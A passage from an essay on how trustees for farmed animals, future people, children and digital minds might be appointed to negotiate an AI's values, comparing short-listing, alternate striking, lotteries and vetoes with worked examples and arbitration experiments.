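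Defenders of the standard version answer that if animals ought to count, then people who had thought long enough under ideal conditions would want the AI to care about them. Moret replies with two invented proposals, one that extrapolates only the wishes of the chief executive of an AI company and another that extrapolates only those of men. Few of us would accept the first proposal just because the chief executive might, on reflection, care equally about everybody. He might not, and everyone else would depend on his goodwill.

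Animals would depend on human goodwill in the same way, and Moret thinks they are at greater risk. People tend to care less about beings who are unlike them, and they already cause immense suffering on factory farms for the sake of taste. A superintelligent AI that shared this indifference could cause far more suffering by spreading wild animals to other planets or running vast numbers of simulations containing minds that suffer. Moret argues that even a small chance of suffering on that scale is a very strong reason to prefer his version. He adds that other reasons might outweigh it, and that it isn't clear which version would be best to attempt in practice.

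The argument also applies to a negotiation. A trustee can win only what the human parties are willing to concede, whereas a being whose interests are part of the AI's goal doesn't depend on their concessions.

But somebody has to decide how to include those interests. Moret cites the researcher Seth Baum, who lists three choices that designers can't leave to the AI: whose interests count (standing), how to find out what those interests are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation).

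Deciding whose preferences count, how to measure them and how to combine them gives the designers power that would otherwise belong to a trustee or to the people who appoint her. If they set the threshold for sentience just above fish, the preferences of fish won't count. Working out what a hen would want if she "knew more" and "thought faster" is as hard as working out whether she would approve of her trustee. The designers could look only at what hens seek and avoid, but then they would need a different method for hens than for people. Giving every individual equal weight might let insects outweigh everyone else if insects are sentient, while weighting by mental complexity could leave hens with very little. Digital minds raise the problem of copies again, since a company could increase the weight of a preference by creating more minds that share it.

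Under Moret's proposal, a trustee would therefore be needed earlier. Otherwise, the developer's designers would make these three choices with nobody present to object on behalf of fish or hens. A trustee could bargain over the method before anyone used it and ask for the right to renegotiate it if the results looked wrong.

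## One AI negotiation with the appointment rule varied

The real cases differed in their subject and the trustee's powers as well as in the appointment rule, so it is hard to tell how much the rule mattered. An invented example can change the rule and keep everything else the same.

Suppose a developer and a public assembly are about to negotiate an AI's values and must first appoint a trustee for farmed animals. Ten candidates are numbered from 1 to 10 by how hard they would press the animals' case. Candidate 1 would accept almost anything, and candidate 10 would fight over every clause. The developer wants the lowest-numbered candidate it can get, and the assembly wants the highest. Both know every candidate's number.

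### Who gets the job under each rule

If the developer chooses alone, it appoints number 1. If the assembly chooses alone, it appoints number 10.

Now suppose the developer lists three candidates and the assembly chooses one of them. The assembly will take the highest number on the list, so the developer lists 1, 2 and 3, and the assembly appoints 3. The assembly's final choice moves the result by only two places, from 1 to 3. If the assembly draws up the list instead, it names 8, 9 and 10, and the developer appoints 8.

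The same reasoning works for any number of candidates N and any list of length k. If the nominator prefers low numbers and the chooser prefers high ones, the nominator lists the k lowest and the chooser takes the highest of them, number k. If their preferences are reversed, the nominator lists the k highest and the chooser takes the lowest of them, number N + 1 − k. With a list of one, like the single name Imerys gave its judge, the nominator decides the appointment. Each extra name moves the result one place towards the chooser's preference, so Israel's minimum of two names left most of the power with the nominators.

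Barberà and Coelho (2010), in *On the rule of k names*, show that many countries have used such lists, some since long ago, and that the length of the list affects the balance of power between the two sides. When a committee draws up the list, the balance also depends on the committee's voting rule. Barberà and Coelho (2017), in *Balancing the power to appoint officers*, study how it changes with the number of candidates each member can vote for.

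A court could also screen the candidates. If it excluded everyone below 5 and the developer then chose from the rest, the developer would appoint 5. The result would be the same if the assembly listed the top six.

A lottery gives 5.5 on average, but one time in five it produces number 1 or number 2.

Alternate striking is a common way to choose an arbitrator, the private judge of a dispute. The two sides take turns removing names until one is left. With ten candidates, whoever starts gets five of the nine strikes. If the developer starts, it removes candidates 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6, and the assembly removes 1, 2, 3 and 4, which leaves candidate 5. If the assembly starts, candidate 6 is left.

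| Rule | Trustee |
|---|---|
| Developer chooses alone | 1 |
| Developer lists three, assembly chooses | 3 |
| Court excludes 1 to 4, developer chooses | 5 |
| Alternate striking, developer starts | 5 |
| Lottery | 5.5 on average |
| Alternate striking, assembly starts | 6 |
| Assembly lists three, developer chooses | 8 |
| Assembly chooses alone | 10 |

A list of five gives the same results as striking. Candidate 5 is chosen if the developer draws up the list, and candidate 6 if the assembly does. With eleven candidates and a list of six, candidate 6 is chosen whoever draws it up.

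The parties could also settle the length of the list themselves, as Barberà and Coelho propose in *Compromising on compromise rules* (2022). In one version, one side names the length and the other decides who draws up the list. If the developer chose a length of three, the assembly would draw up the list and get number 8. If the developer chose seven, the assembly would let the developer draw up the list and get number 7. The developer does best to choose five or six, and either way the trustee is number 6.

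### Two trustees and a padded pool

If the developer and the assembly each appointed one trustee, they would choose candidates 1 and 10, who would probably agree on very little. *Adversarial Selection* (Cohen, Klement and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different way to fill several seats, in which one side divides the candidates into groups and the other picks one person from each.

For two seats and ten candidates, their formula requires a group of three and a group of five, with two people left out. If the developer makes the groups, it puts 1, 2 and 3 in the small group and 4 to 8 in the large one. The assembly then picks the highest number in each, 3 and 8. If the assembly makes the groups, it puts 8, 9 and 10 in the small group and 3 to 7 in the large one. The developer then picks the lowest number in each, so the trustees are again 3 and 8.

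Cohen and colleagues prove that, when both sides know the ranking, no other selection of the same size resembles the whole pool more closely by any of three standard statistical measures. Resembling the pool is a sensible aim for a trial jury, but a trustee for animals doesn't have to resemble the other candidates.

It also makes the pool of candidates worth manipulating. Suppose the developer gets five more people accepted as candidates, all weaker than number 1. With fifteen candidates, each side has seven strikes, and the job goes to the eighth weakest, who was number 3 in the original pool. The developer gets a trustee two or three places weaker without changing the selection rule.

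### When a side can leave the post empty

Under the rules described so far, someone is always appointed. If the developer may reject the whole list, the result depends on how much it minds a vacancy. A developer that is content with the AI's current rules may prefer a vacancy even to candidate number 1, in which case it will reject every list.

But suppose the developer needs new rules soon and would accept anyone up to number 6 to avoid a delay. It would reject everyone on a list of 8, 9 and 10, so the assembly can't get number 8. The assembly's best list contains 6 and two higher numbers, and the developer appoints 6. In general, the number appointed is the lower of N + 1 − k and the highest number the developer will accept.

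The assembly could use the same right. It might think number 3 worse than no trustee, since a weak trustee could make a bad agreement look fair. If it refused everyone below 5, the developer would have to put a 5 on its list or do without a trustee.

A fallback rule can limit these threats, but if a lottery fills the post after sixty days, a side that expects a result worse for it than 5.5 can refuse every name and wait. The developer would do this when faced with 8, 9 and 10, and the assembly when faced with 1, 2 and 3. Whoever writes the fallback rule may therefore have more influence than whoever sets the length of the list.

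### Experiments on choosing an arbitrator

Real people don't always choose as the arithmetic predicts. In *On the Selection of Arbitrators* (2014), De Clippel, Eliaz and Knight tested two procedures on 158 students in New York. Each pair had to settle on one of five options, which were worth between nothing and a dollar to each student. In short-listing, one student listed three options and the other chose one of them. In the veto-rank procedure, which many arbitration agencies use, the students simultaneously submitted their choices, each vetoing two options and ranking the other three. The option with the best combined ranking won, among those neither student had vetoed.

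When the students' preferences were exactly opposed, as in the invented example, both procedures should have led to the middle option. Students missed it in 18% of games under short-listing and 27% under veto-rank. Among students who faced these preferences only after thirty rounds of practice, the figures were 13% and 11%. The choice between the two procedures therefore seems to matter little when experienced opponents have exactly opposed preferences.

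An earlier version, *On the Selection of Arbitrators* (de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight, 2012), also reports results for alternate striking, which did not select the middle option in 16% of games. The rules differed more when the students partly agreed. In one set of games, the students had different favourites but agreed that the other three options were worse than both favourites. Striking still ended with one of those three in 17% of games, and short-listing in 3%.

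Striking did better than short-listing when there was an obvious compromise that both students ranked second. Only 4% of striking games ended with an option that was bad for both, compared with 11% of short-listing games. In the short-listing games, the first student could leave out the compromise and list her own favourite with two options that neither student liked. Some partners then chose one of the bad options, even though this left them worse off, apparently to punish her. Partners rarely did this in the games without a compromise, where the first student had no fairer list to offer. Many students seem to have expected the punishment, since 42% of those who went first included the compromise.

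When two sides' preferences are exactly opposed, neither can punish a greedy list this way, because no candidate is bad for both. But leaving the post empty could also punish a greedy list. If a developer in a hurry listed 1, 2 and 3, the assembly might respond by rejecting all of them.

A later and larger experiment was planned in *Experimental Comparison of Mediation Procedures* (Alós-Ferrer, Barberà and colleagues, 2022) to compare ordinary short-listing with a version in which the parties also settle the length of the list and who writes it. *Fairness vs. Simplicity in Appointment Rules* (Alós-Ferrer, Barberà and colleagues, 2025) reports that procedures with unfair predicted outcomes did poorly compared with those that favour compromise, but that long procedures led people to depart from the predicted play. Letting the parties settle more of the procedure may therefore make the predicted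 outcome fairer but the actual outcome harder to predict.

De Clippel and colleagues examined 750 disputes between public employers and unions in New Jersey, in which each side vetoed three of seven arbitrators. In 87% of cases, both sides vetoed at least one of the same people. Random vetoes would have overlapped in 89% of cases, so the two sides' dislikes were almost unrelated. A developer and an assembly would probably have more strongly opposed preferences, but they might still both reject a candidate who was bad at the job.

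### When one side knows the candidates better

Both sides can read a professional arbitrator's past decisions, but the first trustee for hens in an AI value negotiation would have no such record, and one side might know the candidates much better than the other.

If the developer lists 1, 2 and 3 and the assembly can't tell them apart, the assembly will pick at random and get number 2 on average, a loss of one place. The assembly loses much more from not knowing the candidates when it draws up the list. Suppose it lists three names at random and the developer, who knows everyone's number, chooses the lowest. The lowest of k random names out of N averages (N + 1) ÷ (k + 1), which here is 11 ÷ 4, or 2.75. A well-informed assembly would have got 8.

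The right to nominate is of little use to a body that can't investigate the candidates. The assembly would need a budget to investigate them and time to question people who have worked with each one.

### When the boldest candidate wins least

Each candidate's number measures how hard she would press, which may differ from how much she would win. Suppose candidate 1 makes one demand, candidate 2 makes two, and so on up to candidate 10. The other parties accept candidate 1's demand 10 times out of 11, both of candidate 2's demands 9 times out of 11, and so on down to all ten of candidate 10's demands once in 11. If they refuse, the animals get nothing. Candidate i then wins i × (11 − i) ÷ 11 concessions on average.

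| Candidate | Demands | Chance of acceptance | Average concessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 91% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 73% | 2.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 55% | 2.7 |
| 8 | 8 | 27% | 2.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 9% | 0.9 |

An assembly that looked only at zeal would want candidate 10, who wins no more than candidate 1. A developer could exploit this by listing candidates 1, 2 and 10. Even if the assembly noticed this and chose candidate 2, it would win 1.6 concessions on average, less than the 2.2 it would win with candidate 3 from the developer's original list.

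The chances of acceptance in this table are made up, and there is little direct evidence about how hard-line trustees fare. De Clippel and colleagues cite an experiment in which one person proposed how to divide some money and the other could refuse, leaving both with nothing. People rejected an 80/20 split 44% of the time when the proposer could have offered equal shares, but only 18% of the time when the proposer had no alternative. This suggests that negotiators may punish a demand they think is unreasonable even when refusing leaves them worse off. But a trustee who never risks a refusal will probably ask for too little, and a patient hard-liner may make later demands look moderate.

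An appointing body could learn more by watching the candidates in a mock negotiation. It would see who can explain a technical clause, who concedes too early, and who loses a good offer by insisting on a perfect one.

### A procedure for each voiceless party

For farmed animals, each recognised animal organisation should nominate one candidate. A court would remove anyone with a conflict of interest or no record of work with farmed animals, and the developer could then strike one name. A jury drawn by lot should watch the remaining candidates negotiate and then choose the trustee.

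If the organisations nominated 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, the developer would probably strike 10, and even jurors who cared mostly about cheap chicken couldn't choose anyone below 6. The developer would also find it harder to reject the winner after removing the candidate it feared most. The drawbacks are that even a brilliant 10 would never get the job, and that the developer would have a strong reason to dispute which organisations qualified.

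For **future people**, experts should draw up the list of candidates, because few organisations can claim to know what people in 2150 will need from an AI. After an open call, the experts would check applicants' knowledge and independence and list about half of those who qualified. A jury instructed to act for later generations would then choose from the list.

A lottery can produce an odd jury, such as one in which hardly anybody gives much weight to the voiceless party. Cohen and colleagues describe Flanagan's proposed remedy for trial juries, which is to draw several whole juries and let each side strike some of them. The organiser could draw seven juries of 30 people, and the developer and the assembly would each strike three. This should remove the most extreme juries on both sides, but it means recruiting 210 people to use 30. It also can't correct a bias towards the present that all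 seven juries share.

**Children** can take part at every stage. *Shortlisting* (2026) points out that a shortlist can come from a sample of those concerned, outside experts or a mixture. A mixture seems best here, with young adults who grew up with chatbots working alongside experts on child development. Children would then question the candidates and could veto any of them, and a panel of children's commissioners from several countries would appoint one of the rest.

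The children's veto would work like the court's exclusion of weak candidates. If the children rejected candidates 1 to 4, commissioners who wanted to avoid conflict could appoint no one weaker than candidate 5. But children might also reject a shy candidate who would have bargained well. The process would also be slow, because the organisers would have to repeat the interviews in several languages.

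For digital minds, the developer should have the least say in choosing the trustee, because it knows far more about its systems than anyone else. Independent researchers who disagree about whether AI systems have interests would draw up a list of five candidates. The developer could add one name, which its models could veto. A court or public agency would appoint the trustee and could order the developer to let the trustee examine its systems.

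The drawback is that the trustee would need help from the company's staff to understand the models. The agency would also have to judge how seriously to take the possibility that AI systems have interests, because a trustee who was sure they had none would have nothing to ask for.
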